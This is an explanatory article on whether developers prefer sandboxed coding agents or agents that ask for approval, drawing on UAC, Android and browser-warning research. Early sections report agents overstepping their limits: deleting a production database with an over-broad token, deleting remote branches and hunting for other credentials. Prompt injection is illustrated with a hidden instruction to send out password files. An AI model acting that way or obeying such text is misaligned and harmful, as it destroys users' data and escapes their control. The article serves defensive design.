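# Will developers accept sandboxed AI agents, or prefer agents that ask for approval?

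## What is the difference between a sandboxed agent and one that asks for approval?

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Cursor, is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and uses other tools to carry out software tasks. It often works on the developer's own computer, with their files and passwords within reach, so its makers restrict what it can do unsupervised. One way is an approval prompt, which stops the agent until the user allows or denies an action. Another is a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach. Prompts interrupt the developer, while sandboxes need setting up and cause some ordinary commands to fail.

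A session starts with a request in plain language, such as "fix the bug in the date picker". The model reads the relevant files, changes some of them, runs the tests, reads the output and tries again. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains that an agent, unlike a chatbot, can search files, use login keys and call outside services, so it can act on a wrong guess.

Approval prompts and sandboxes act at different times. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code decides whether to allow a command before it runs, based on its text. The operating system enforces the sandbox on the running process, outside the model's control, so the limit holds even when a command does more than its name suggests.

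### How a coding agent does harm

Agents cause some harm by accident. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reported in September 2026 that Claude Code had allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a testing environment that contained junctions, which are Windows pointers to folders stored elsewhere. It treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them into the live working files and deleted those too.

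An agent can also go beyond what the user asked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases adapted from the company's internal incident log. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and it issued a delete command for branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the local copies. In another, an agent that hit a login error began searching configuration files for other credentials.

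The best-known case is PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database and its backups. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy used for testing, when it ran into a credentials problem. It found an access token with far broader rights than the task needed and deleted a storage volume with a single call to the cloud provider, Railway. The agent said it had wrongly guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The founder's account calls for some caution because, as Landymore notes in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, it relies heavily on the agent's own explanation of its behaviour. Landymore also notes that Railway later restored the data.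 PocketOS had written safety rules into its project configuration, but these were instructions to the model, and nothing outside the model enforced them.

Prompt injection differs from both because it involves an attacker, who hides instructions in material the agent reads to divert it from its user's task. A web page might tell the agent to download and run a program, or a file might tell it to post the project's passwords to some address "for validation". The independent developer Simon Willison accepts that accidental damage is a real problem but worries more about prompt injection. Anthropic adds the possibility that a model pursues a goal of its own, though it said when it introduced auto mode that it had not seen this in practice.

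An approval prompt protects against all of these only if the user recognises the bad action. A sandbox works without the user noticing anything, but it only limits what the agent can reach, so an agent that may write to the project folder can also wreck it. In the PocketOS case, a sandbox with no network access would have blocked the call to Railway. In the case of the 48,000 files, a sandbox would have helped only if the live files were outside the area where the agent could write, and Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not run on native Windows anyway.

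### One task in three set-ups

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the fix needs a new package from the internet. The agent must then run the tests, commit the change (record it in the project's history) and push the branch (upload it to a shared server such as GitHub).

| Step | Approval for each action (Claude Code in Manual mode) | Sandbox with escalation requests (Codex by default) | Bypass mode |
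|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Edit the faulty file | User decides | Runs | Runs |
| Install the package | User decides | User decides: needs the network | Runs |
| Run the tests | User decides | Runs | Runs |
| Commit the change | User decides | User decides: writes to a protected folder | Runs |
| Push the branch | User decides | User decides: needs the network | Runs |

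Anthropic says that in Manual mode, Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. That makes five stops here, and more if the tests fail, because each new attempt requires another edit and another test run. The developer can avoid some of these stops with an allow-rule, a saved setting that lets a class of commands, such as those that run the project's tests, run without a prompt.

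Codex stops for approval at fewer points. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that by default the agent can edit files and run commands in the workspace, which is the current project folder plus temporary directories, but has no network access. To do something its sandbox does not permit, it makes an escalation request. Installing the package and pushing the branch both require a request because they need the network. So does the commit, because Git, the program that keeps the project's history, stores it in a folder named `.git`, which Codex makes read-only even though it is inside the workspace. But the tests can fail ten times without a request, provided they need nothing from outside the sandbox. The number of prompts in Manual mode grows with the number of actions, while in the sandbox it grows only with the number of actions the sandbox does not permit.

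Claude Code also has a sandbox, which the user must turn on. It covers shell commands but not the agent's own file-editing tools, so in Manual mode Claude Code would still ask before making the edit. It also asks the first time a command needs a new network domain. If the user agrees, Claude Code adds the domain to a list and the command stays in the sandbox.

Bypass mode turns approval prompts off. It is called bypassPermissions in Claude Code and Full Access in Codex. Full Access also removes the sandbox, and one command-line flag for it is `--yolo`. In the example, no step would pause for approval, and the model alone would decide what to run. Claude Code still prompts for a few actions, such as deleting the user's whole home directory.

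Suppose the new package's documentation contains a hidden instruction to send the project's password file to an outside address, and the agent follows it. In Manual mode, the user sees another approval prompt and has to notice that it differs from the earlier ones. Codex's sandbox blocks the transfer unless the user grants an escalation request. In bypass mode, the agent sends the file without asking. The sandbox may not help at all if the malicious code is in the package's installation script, because granting an escalation request in Codex lets a command run outside the sandbox. A user who approves the installation this way also lets the script run there.

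### Two controls that combine

Approval and sandboxing are separate controls, and most products combine them. Codex has a setting for each. The sandbox mode determines what a command can reach, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask.

OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists three sandbox modes. In `read-only`, the agent can inspect files but needs approval to change them or run commands. In `workspace-write`, the default for local work, it can edit files and run routine commands within the workspace. The `danger-full-access` mode removes the limits. OpenAI's *Permissions* documents a newer feature, still in beta, that lets users define their own finer limits. The main approval policies are `on-request`, where the agent asks before going beyond the sandbox, and `never`, where it doesn't ask. A `granular` policy keeps some categories of approval prompt and automatically rejects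 the rest.

The combinations behave quite differently:

- `workspace-write` with `on-request` is the default that the table shows.
- `workspace-write` with `never` keeps the boundary but removes the questions. An action that needs to cross the boundary fails, and the agent has to find another way or give up.
- `read-only` with `never` suits automated jobs that only inspect code.
- `danger-full-access` with `never` is Full Access.

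Codex also had a policy close to approval for each action, called `untrusted`, until OpenAI retired it on 20 August 2026. Under this policy, the agent ran known harmless commands without asking, but asked before anything that could change the machine, even where the sandbox already contained it. Vaughan (2026) points out in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* that teams who relied on the policy to review changes inside the workspace must now write rules for particular commands, such as one that forces a prompt before every `git push`. In projects the user has marked as untrusted, Codex still asks before running any command that no rule allows.

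The removal of Codex's `untrusted` policy shows how much approval can depend on the sandbox. A developer might have paired `untrusted` with full access, to leave the agent unrestricted but see every step. Crosley (2026), in *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*, explains that `on-request` does not reproduce this, because its usual triggers are leaving the sandbox and using the network, and full access leaves no boundary to cross. Codex's label for `on-request`, "Ask for approval", can mislead, because in the default set-up the agent asks only when an action would cross the sandbox boundary.

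Claude Code's sandbox offers a similar choice. With auto-allow, commands inside the sandbox run without a prompt. With regular permissions, the user still gets prompts, and so has to deal with both the sandbox's restrictions and the interruptions.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each introduced an automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in the user's place. Codex's Auto-review decides whether to allow requests to go beyond the sandbox, but doesn't change the sandbox's limits. Claude Code's auto mode reviews actions whether or not a sandbox is on. Anthropic announced that auto mode would replace per-action approval as the default on most paid plans from 14 August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

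### The kinds of friction

Friction is the time, attention and setup that a security measure requires from its user, and the work that fails because of it. Developers may tolerate some of these much more than others.

The main drawback of approval prompts is that they interrupt developers. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that constant clicking slows development and leads to approval fatigue, in which people scrutinize requests less and less as they accumulate. A sandbox reduces interruptions but doesn't eliminate them, because each escalation request is also a prompt.

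*Setup* is mostly work for sandbox users, and the amount depends on the operating system. Mac users have nothing extra to install. On Linux, Codex users should install a separate program called bubblewrap, according to its documentation, and Claude Code requires both bubblewrap and a second package. On Ubuntu 24.04, users may also have to load a security profile with administrator commands before either sandbox will work. Sandboxes also need upkeep, because new tools need new exceptions. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance" for this reason, though in a post promoting auto mode as the alternative.

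Commands that fail in a sandbox are harder to plan for. The container tool `docker` does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and the test runner `jest` can hang there until the user adds an option. The error may look like a fault in the project, so somebody has to work out that the sandbox caused it. Claude Code can often identify the cause itself and ask to retry the command outside the sandbox.

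*Delay* from an approval prompt lasts until a person responds, so the agent's work stops if that person is at lunch. An automated reviewer can add a short pause while a model checks a command before it runs. According to Anthropic, sandboxing itself adds little delay beyond slightly slower file operations.

Developers can trade one drawback for another. Listing the permitted domains in advance takes setup time but reduces later interruptions. If a developer chooses `never` in Codex, commands that would have prompted for approval fail instead. Running `docker` outside the sandbox stops the failures but removes the sandbox's protection for that tool.

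### What "accept" could mean

A claim that developers accept sandboxed agents could mean several things, and the evidence for one is poor evidence for another.

Developers who use a sandboxed agent may only be leaving a default on. Codex applies its sandbox automatically, so a developer who has never opened the settings counts as a sandbox user. A usage figure that includes such developers reflects OpenAI's choice more than their own preferences. At most, it shows that the sandbox did not cause enough friction to make them look for a way to turn it off.

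Accepting a sandboxed agent could mean that developers choose the sandbox. In Claude Code, the user has to type `/sandbox` and pick a mode, which is better evidence of a preference. Even then, commands may run without a sandbox, because if a required package is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs them anyway.

Accepting a sandbox could also mean leaving it on after it has broken something. This is the most demanding sense of acceptance and probably the most informative, but it depends on how easy the sandbox is to turn off. In OpenAI's desktop app, Full Access does not appear in the menu until the user enables it in the settings, according to OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide. Claude Code's keyboard shortcut does not include bypassPermissions unless the user started the session with that option available. An employer can also lock the sandbox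 on, and then its continued use is not evidence of what the developer wants.

Developers can also switch off either approval or a sandbox only in part. For example, a developer can stay in Manual mode but save a rule that allows every Python command. Anthropic regards such rules as practically equivalent to allowing any command, since a Python command can do almost anything. That developer still counts as a user of an agent that asks for approval, but may hardly ever see a prompt.

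## How did people respond when operating systems, phones and browsers kept asking?

Approval prompts are much older than coding agents, and the best field evidence about them comes from studies of Windows, Android and web browsers. Participants were mostly members of the public, so the results may not fully apply to developers, but most of the prompts served the same purpose as an agent's.

### Why Windows Vista prompted so often

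Before Microsoft released Windows Vista in 2007, most home users had full administrator rights, and so did every program they started. A virus that reached the machine could turn off the firewall or take over the system. Vista's User Account Control (UAC) started programs with only ordinary rights, even for administrators. If a program needed more, the screen dimmed and the user had to choose in a dialog whether to allow it or cancel. People without administrator rights had to enter an administrator's password.

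Users often saw this dialog right after asking for the action it described. Hiskey, who led the UAC work at Microsoft, explained why in *Reducing Elevation Prompts in RC1*, a June 2006 post written while Vista was still in testing. Windows lets one program send keystrokes to another, and people who control a computer by voice depend on this. Malware can send keystrokes too, so Windows couldn't tell whether a person or a malicious program had opened something, and it had to check with the user.

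Hiskey hoped users would learn to allow a prompt that followed from something they had just done, and cancel one that appeared unexpectedly, such as while they were reading email. This could only work if prompts were rare. They weren't rare in the test versions, and Hiskey called reducing them the team's main job before release.

Many of the excess prompts came from software whose developers had always assumed it would run with administrator rights. In *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* (2009), Russinovich gives the example of programs that saved their settings in a system-wide part of Windows when each user's private area would have worked just as well. Microsoft had made similar mistakes. In Windows XP, for example, users needed administrator rights even to view the time zone.

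In October 2008, Microsoft vice president Fathi published usage data in *User Account Control* (UAC) from customers who had agreed to share it. In Vista's first months, 775,312 different applications and tasks produced prompts, and people saw at least one prompt in half of their sessions. A session ran from logging on to logging off, or for 24 hours. Windows itself produced about 40% of all prompts. Some actions produced two in a row, because Internet Explorer warned about a downloaded program immediately before UAC showed its own dialog.

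Microsoft intended some of this irritation. At a security conference in 2008, David Cross, a manager who had helped develop UAC, said its purpose was "to annoy users. I'm serious", according to CRN's *Microsoft Exec* (2008). He said Microsoft wanted people to stop running as administrators and software companies to stop writing programs that needed administrator rights. The pressure on software companies seems to have worked. By August 2008, the number of applications and tasks that produced prompts had fallen to 168,149, and the share of sessions with a prompt had fallen to 33%. Fathi adds that the share of sessions probably fell partly because the machines were older, since people install most of their software when a computer is new.

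### What Vista's users did with the prompts

Home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after Service Pack 1, its first major update. In a laboratory study at Microsoft, only 13% of participants could say specifically why they were seeing a UAC dialog, and some did not remember seeing one. Fathi worried that users were responding out of habit. In an independent study, Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010) watched and interviewed people at their computers and also found that most did not understand the prompts or consider them carefully.

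The approval rate alone is weak evidence that users were careless. Most of the prompts probably came from legitimate software that the user wanted to run, and someone who read every word would have approved those too. To tell whether users considered the prompts or approved them automatically, Microsoft would have needed to know how many requests should have been refused, and Fathi does not give that number. The laboratory result is stronger evidence, because someone who cannot say why a dialog appeared can hardly have judged the request. Approvals also rose slightly as prompts became less common, so a reduction of that size did not make people noticeably more selective.

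Cross said that 88% of Vista users kept UAC on, disputing the popular belief that frustrated users were disabling it. But UAC was on by default, and Fathi admitted that the setting to disable it was hard to find. The 88% therefore doesn't show how many users were content with the prompts, just as a count of developers who have never opened Codex's sandbox settings wouldn't show how many prefer the sandbox.

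Microsoft also tried better wording. In tests of new dialogs for Windows 7, 83% of participants could explain why the dialog had appeared, up from 13% in an earlier test. Fathi does not say how many people took part in either test, and it is easier to understand a dialog in a laboratory than to keep reading them at home.

### What fewer prompts cost in Windows 7

Vista had offered two settings, all prompts or none. Windows 7, released in 2009, offered four, and its default prompted only when a program from outside Windows requested administrator rights. Users no longer had to confirm settings they changed in a control panel. Microsoft's post *User Account Control (UAC)* argued that this default would let people concentrate on the remaining prompts. Computerworld reported the company's claim that users would see 29% fewer prompts than in Vista.

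*Update on UAC* (DeVaan, 2009) describes how Microsoft tested this default on ordinary users of an early build, giving half of them the new setting and half the old one. People who saw more than two prompts in a session found them irritating and disruptive. That many prompts appeared in 1 in 6.7 sessions under the old setting and 1 in 24 under the new one. Malware infections did not differ meaningfully between the groups.

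The result on infections offers limited reassurance, because DeVaan gives no group sizes and infections may have been too rare to reveal a difference between the groups. Attackers also had little reason yet to write malware for a default that almost nobody was using.

To avoid the prompts, Windows 7 silently raised the rights of its own programs, a feature Microsoft called auto-elevation. In most cases, a program qualified if it carried the Windows digital signature, sat in a folder that ordinary users could not change and included a setting that marked it as eligible. Microsoft excluded the command prompt, which can run any script. Three years earlier, Hiskey had warned against a very similar approach because malware could start Windows programs that gained full rights silently and use them to, for example, add a new administrator account.

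Testers of the trial version found a serious gap. A program could turn UAC off without a prompt, because changing UAC's settings counted as changing a Windows setting. DeVaan defended the design, arguing that malware would already have to be running on the machine to exploit the gap. A day or two later, Microsoft agreed that changes to UAC's settings would trigger a prompt (Prince, 2009).

Russinovich, an engineer at Microsoft, conceded that malware could still gain administrator rights by inserting its code into Windows Explorer, which Windows trusted. But he argued that Vista's setting was no safer, because malware already on the machine could replace the program a user was about to approve, or trigger a prompt that would fool even a careful person. On this view, the extra prompts had taken up users' time and given them little protection.

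Google Project Zero, a team of security researchers, gave a less favourable account in 2026. In Vista, most ways of gaining administrator rights still showed the user a prompt. Auto-elevation made it possible to avoid the prompt by repurposing trusted programs. One public collection now lists 81 techniques for getting around UAC, and malware regularly uses known ones. Microsoft has closed some of the 81, and the list covers UAC as a whole, so the total does not measure the effect of the Windows 7 change alone. But it suggests that Russinovich was too quick to treat the two settings as equivalent.

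Microsoft has since partly reversed the decision. In *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (2025), it acknowledges that malware can exploit auto-elevation and describes a Windows 11 feature that removes it. Users must confirm every administrative action with a fingerprint, their face or a PIN, and Microsoft warns that they may see more prompts. The company disabled the feature in December 2025 because of a technical problem and has since released it again. IT-Administrator's *Administratorschutz in Windows 11 aktivieren* reports that the feature is off by default, although the security settings Microsoft recommends to organisations turn it on. Microsoft documentation from April 2026 advised against using it on machines that need Hyper-V, which runs virtual machines, or the Windows Subsystem for Linux, and many developers use one or both.

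### Permissions on Android phones

Android runs each app in its own sandbox, and an app needs permission to reach outside it, for example to send text messages or read the phone's location. These permissions are much like an agent's escalation requests. In early versions of Android, users saw the full list of permissions once, on the last screen before installation, and had to either accept them all or not install the app.

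*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied how well that screen worked. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users recruited through in-app advertisements and observed 25 more in person. They told those 25 that the study was about how people choose apps and did not mention security. Each of them installed a coupon app on their own phone while talking through what they were doing. Afterwards the researchers asked what the permissions screen had shown.

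In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. In the observed group, 4 of 24 people (17%) looked, 10 knew that the screen listed permissions but did not look, and 10 did not know it listed them. Because the observed group was small, the true share of people who look could be between 5% and 37%. But the two groups were recruited differently and gave similar results, which makes the figure more believable.

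Android showed permission warnings for about 90% of apps. Ten study participants knew about the list of permissions but ignored it, and three of them said, without being asked, that they used to read it. One participant had worried about apps that requested the phone's location, but gradually stopped worrying because so many apps requested it.

Reading the permission list did not help much either. Survey respondents answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. Those who said they looked at permissions averaged 30% correct answers, against 19% for the rest. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, but about half of all answers contained something correct.

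The screen's layout caused some mistakes. It listed the permission to make phone calls under a large heading about services that cost money, and almost as many people thought the permission allowed credit card purchases as knew that it allowed calls.

Felt and colleagues thought the screen could still be useful. A majority of survey respondents said they had rejected an app at least once because of its permissions, and 20% of the observed group could describe such an occasion in detail. The researchers suggested that this attentive minority could protect other users by writing about permissions in app reviews, which most people did read. Six of the 25 had already learned about permissions that way. Users of agents have no similar safeguard, because usually only one person sees each request.

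Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, studied how apps used their permissions after installation. They gave 36 people modified phones to use as their own for a week. The phones logged every use of a permission and occasionally took a screenshot when an app used a sensitive one, such as permission to read text messages or the phone's location. At the end of the week, participants looked at their screenshots, learned what the app had been doing when each was taken and said whether they would have prevented it.

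Thirty of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one request, and together they wanted to block 35% of the 423 requests they reviewed. They thought about half of the unwanted requests were irrelevant to the app's purpose. "It wasn't doing anything that needed my current location," one participant said. They had accepted all of the permissions when they installed the apps, so that approval was a poor guide to what they wanted.

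But asking about every request would have been impractical, because apps used the sensitive permissions 213 times an hour for each person, or about once every 20 seconds. Across all permissions, about three-quarters of requests came when the user had no sign that the app was running.

The 35% figure also has a weakness. Participants gave their answers after the event, so choosing to block a request didn't stop any app from working. Wijesekera and colleagues mention an earlier system that did withhold data from apps or feed them false data, and it broke functions in a third of the apps its makers tested.

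With Android 6 in 2015, Google changed permissions so that an app asks for access to things like location or the camera the first time it needs it, and the user can refuse and still use the app. *Exploring Decision Making with Android's Runtime Permission Dialogs* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) followed 157 people for six weeks and asked them for their reasons just after they had decided. They granted 84% of requests.

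People refused about one in six live requests, whereas participants in the earlier study would have blocked about one in three of the requests they reviewed afterward. The two studies had different participants and covered different requests, and a live dialog often appears just when the person wants to use the feature. Wijesekera and colleagues warned that someone may sensibly let an app read their location while they are looking at a map, and the app can then keep reading it when they are doing something else. An allow-rule for a coding agent carries a similar risk, because the developer approves a class of commands with one harmless example in mind.

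### Browser warnings that people did heed

Vista and Android can give the impression that people ignore whatever appears in front of them. The record of web browsers is more mixed.

A browser shows a certificate warning when it cannot confirm a website's identity. Someone may be intercepting the connection, but more often the site's owner has let a certificate expire or set it up wrongly. In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) surveyed more than 400 internet users about these warnings, then tested five designs, three from existing browsers and two of their own, on 100 people in a laboratory. Their own designs worked significantly better, but too many people still went on to the site under every design. The researchers concluded that browsers should block dangerous connections outright and stop warning about harmless ones, so that users would have fewer decisions to make.

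People in laboratory studies may take risks they would avoid at home, because they know a researcher has arranged the task. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) avoided this problem by using anonymous data from people's own browsers, covering more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through about a tenth of malware and phishing warnings in Firefox and about a quarter in Chrome. They clicked through about a third of certificate warnings in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

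People turned back at most of the malware and phishing warnings, which is evidence against the view that users dismiss every warning by reflex. These warnings were usually right, because the browser showed them only for sites on a list of known threats.

The gap between Chrome's and Firefox's click-through rates on certificate warnings shows how much browser design can matter. Firefox let users save a permanent exception for a site, so someone who used a badly configured site every day might click through the warning only once. In Chrome, the same person would see the warning repeatedly, and each click would count. Firefox also required more clicks to continue. Either difference could raise Chrome's rate even if its users were just as careful as Firefox's.

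Websites began asking visitors for permission to send notifications of news and offers, often as soon as the page loaded. Mozilla (2019), in *Reducing Notification Permission Prompt Spam in Firefox*, counted about 18 million of these requests in one month among users of Firefox's test version. Users accepted fewer than 3% of them and dismissed most without answering. Almost a fifth of the requests led the user to leave the site immediately. The same users accepted about 85% of requests to use the camera or microphone.

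Mozilla and Google responded by making the requests less intrusive. In early 2020, Firefox began showing a small icon instead of the dialog until the visitor interacted with the page, and Chrome introduced a quieter version for users who usually refused and for sites with low acceptance rates.

### What separates the prompts people approved from the ones they refused

Operating system, phone and browser prompts differed in how often they appeared, how often they were false alarms and whether refusing them blocked what the user was trying to do.

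| Prompt | How often it appeared | False alarms | Effect of refusing | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAC in Vista | In a third to a half of sessions | Probably almost all | The program or change is blocked | 89–91% approved |
| Android list at installation | For about 90% of apps | Probably most | No app | 17% looked at it |
| Android dialog at first use | Once or a few times per app | Depends on what the user wants | One feature may not work | 84% approved |
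| Certificate warning | Repeatedly on a badly configured site | Many | No access to the site | About 33% clicked through in Firefox, 70% in Chrome |
| Malware or phishing warning | Rarely | Few | No access to the site | About 10% clicked through in Firefox, 25% in Chrome |
| Notification request | On many sites | No danger to warn of | Usually nothing | Under 3% accepted |

How often people were asked doesn't fully explain how they responded. People saw notification requests constantly and still refused or ignored nearly all of them. They were in the habit of clearing dialogs, and dismissing a notification request was the quickest way to clear it. Cancelling a UAC prompt also cleared it, but then the program didn't start. Laboratory work on habituation, the decline in a person's response to a repeated stimulus, can explain why people stop reading the dialogs, but which button they press seems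 to depend more on what they were trying to do.

False alarms probably matter too. Certificate warnings and malware warnings both appear before a person reaches a website. Malware warnings are less often false, and people obeyed them more often. But the warnings also differed in wording and in how alarming they looked, and none of these studies varied one factor while holding the others constant.

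An agent that asks for approval at every step is most like UAC in Vista on all three counts. Claude Code in Manual mode stops about five times during the small bug fix described earlier, more than the two prompts per session that DeVaan's users would put up with. Almost all of those requests are harmless. If the developer refuses one, the package does not install or the tests do not run, and the work stops.

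As Russinovich points out, Vista's UAC dialog named a program and its publisher, and a user who approved it gave that program administrator rights for whatever it did next. A coding agent usually shows the command it wants to run, so a developer who reads it has something more specific to judge than Vista's users did.

Developers may look more closely at an agent's requests to act outside its sandbox if those requests are rarer, as Microsoft hoped users would with prompts when it designed Windows 7. But a sandbox does little to reduce the pressure to approve each request, because the developer often needs the step it would allow.

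## Why do people stop reading prompts, and can better prompts prevent it?

Researchers give two main explanations for why people stop reading prompts. One is habituation, which can set in even when a person means to stay alert. The other is that reading every prompt takes more time than it saves, so people sensibly stop. If habituation is the cause, changing the prompt's appearance each time should restore some attention. If people are saving time by skipping prompts that almost never matter, they need fewer prompts or more accurate ones.

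### Habituation

Researchers long had to infer habituation from people's behavior alone. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, looked for it with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a scan that shows which parts of the brain are active. When people saw the same security warnings repeatedly, activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling after that.

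The usual explanation is that a person forms a mental model of something on first seeing it. When the person sees it again, the brain compares it with the model, and if the two match, the person relies on the model and looks less closely. This happens unconsciously, so deciding to be careful may not prevent it. Attention partly recovers after a break.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, studied the process over longer periods. In their first experiment, 15 people each lay in a scanner at the same time of day for five consecutive days and viewed 260 images of security warnings and ordinary software screens each day. An eye tracker counted the points on each warning where their gaze settled. The average fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

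In the second experiment, 102 students used their own Android phones to install and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks, from an app store that the researchers secretly ran. The instructions told them to refuse any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card, and they had to pass a quiz on the list before they started. In the group whose warnings always looked the same, students saw fewer than five warnings a day, but the share of risky apps they refused fell from 87% at the beginning to 55% at the end.

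Ignorance doesn't explain the decline, because at the end of the three weeks participants rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6 out of 7 on average, and about the safe ones at 2. The decline also happened even though the permissions listed in the warnings changed from app to app and only the design stayed the same. A coding agent's approval prompts likewise keep the same design while the command changes each time.

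Habits may also carry over from one kind of dialog to another. Böhme and Köpsell (2010, *Trained to accept?*) showed versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People consented less often when the request was polite or the button text made clear that they had a choice. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more they accepted it blindly, judging by response times and visits to the help page. The researchers suspect that years of compulsory licence agreements had trained people to accept, though the experiment did not test this. If they are right, a developer may approve an agent's first prompt automatically because it resembles hundreds of earlier ones from other programs.

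### When skipping a prompt saves more than it risks

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that people who ignore security advice are usually making a good decision. He compares the effort of following a piece of advice with the harm it prevents. Following it is worthwhile only if

cost of the effort < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm.

If an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up, the average loss is six minutes per user a year, or about one second a day. A precaution that takes each user longer than that wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly.

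Herley applied this to browser certificate warnings and could not find evidence that they had saved a single user from harm. Attackers in 2009 rarely used certificates on their fake sites, because a site without one produced no warning. Nearly every warning was therefore a false alarm, and people who clicked through were right to do so.

The same calculation applies to coding agents. A developer who gets 200 approval prompts a day (forty small bug fixes with five prompts each) and takes 10 seconds to read each one would spend about 33 minutes a day reading prompts. The developer has to weigh that time against the chance that a prompt is dangerous, the chance of recognising the danger, and the loss if the prompt goes through. The table shows how large the loss must be for this reading to break even, assuming 230 working days a year and 20 a month.

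| A dangerous request appears | Break-even loss if the developer catches every one | Break-even loss if the developer catches half |
|---|---|---|
| Once a week | 2.8 hours of work | 5.6 hours |
| Once a month | 11 hours | 22 hours |
| Once a year | 128 hours | 256 hours |

If the worst likely outcome is a damaged file that Git can restore in five minutes, reading every prompt is a poor use of time on every row of the table. But a single mistake could waste far more than 256 hours if the agent can reach a production database, as it could at PocketOS. A developer could therefore be right to skip prompts in a backed-up project with no passwords in it, but still need to read them an hour later in another project.

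The calculation also depends on who suffers the loss. Herley notes that banks usually refunded victims of online fraud, which gave their customers even less reason to take precautions. The 33 minutes come out of an employed developer's own working day, whereas a leaked customer database mostly hurts the employer and its customers. Skipping prompts can therefore make sense for the developer even when the company would be better off if the developer read them.

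Approval prompts also compete for effort with employees' other security tasks. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. Their willingness to comply depended on the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, and on what they thought compliance would do for the organisation. The researchers compare this willingness to a budget that managers can use up. Sasse, in *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, adds that perceived effort matters more than measurable effort, and that it accumulates across tasks. When the budget runs out, people turn to workarounds such as "mouse-jigglers", which keep a computer from locking its screen. Turning on bypass mode after a morning of approval prompts is a similar workaround.

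Seventeen interviews can suggest such a budget but can't establish its size. They do help explain why ten seconds may feel longer, since a prompt also breaks the developer's concentration. The 33 minutes don't include that lost concentration.

### How the two explanations compare

Both explanations predict that people will approve more and read less as prompts accumulate. Their predictions differ when a prompt's appearance changes but the risk stays the same. Herley's account predicts no change in behavior, because reading the prompt takes the same effort and brings the same benefit as before.

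Vance and colleagues showed the other half of their students warnings that looked different each time, using 16 versions, half of them animated. These students also refused 87% of risky apps at first, but after three weeks they still refused 76%, against 55% in the group with the unchanging design. Habituation explains that gap of 21 percentage points better than a cost-benefit calculation, which doesn't account for it, although a warning that moves or changes colour may also have struck some people as more serious.

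Nobody was harmed by installing a risky app, so participants may also have learned that the warnings didn't signal real danger. Vance and colleagues call this the "crying wolf" effect and accept that it may have contributed. Since it applied to both groups, it could explain the 11-point decline among the students who saw changing warnings, and perhaps a similar amount of the 32-point decline among the others.

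Other evidence supports Herley. Browser malware warnings were usually correct, and users still heeded most of them, so their responses had not become wholly automatic.

If only one of 200 prompts might matter, it would be sensible to glance at a command that lists files and study one that uploads them. But people have to notice which prompts need studying. Vance and colleagues cite an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people clicked through a rapid series of identical dialogs before the text changed. Only 14% recognised the change immediately. In a second experiment, showing the dialog more often cut the share who recognised a change to a third. Some of these people may have stopped reading for good reasons and others out of habit, but either way they would have missed a dangerous request. Herley's argument justifies ignoring harmless prompts, but it doesn't explain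 how people could ignore only those.

### Changing the look of a prompt, or slowing it down

The 21-point gap makes varying a prompt's design the best supported of the simple fixes. Vance and colleagues also describe an earlier laboratory study by Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón, in which people in risky situations ignored a warning less often when its buttons were shuffled.

This may not work well in a coding agent. More than a third of the warnings in the app store experiment listed a permission that participants were supposed to refuse, so the extra attention was useful. Nearly all of an agent's requests are harmless, so a dialog that turned red or shook 200 times a day would mostly draw attention to requests that didn't need it, and by Herley's reasoning the developer would be worse off. The students also saw fewer than five warnings a day, and even the changing warnings lost some of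 their effect within three weeks.

A forced delay keeps the approve button inactive for a few seconds so that nobody can click it by reflex. Neither Vance and colleagues nor Böhme and Köpsell tested one. A three-second delay on each of 200 prompts a day would add 10 minutes for someone who would otherwise have clicked at once, but nothing for someone who already reads each prompt for 10 seconds. However, a delay doesn't ensure that anyone reads the prompt. A developer with other work open can switch to another window until the button becomes active, while the agent sits idle.

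### Prompts that explain the consequences

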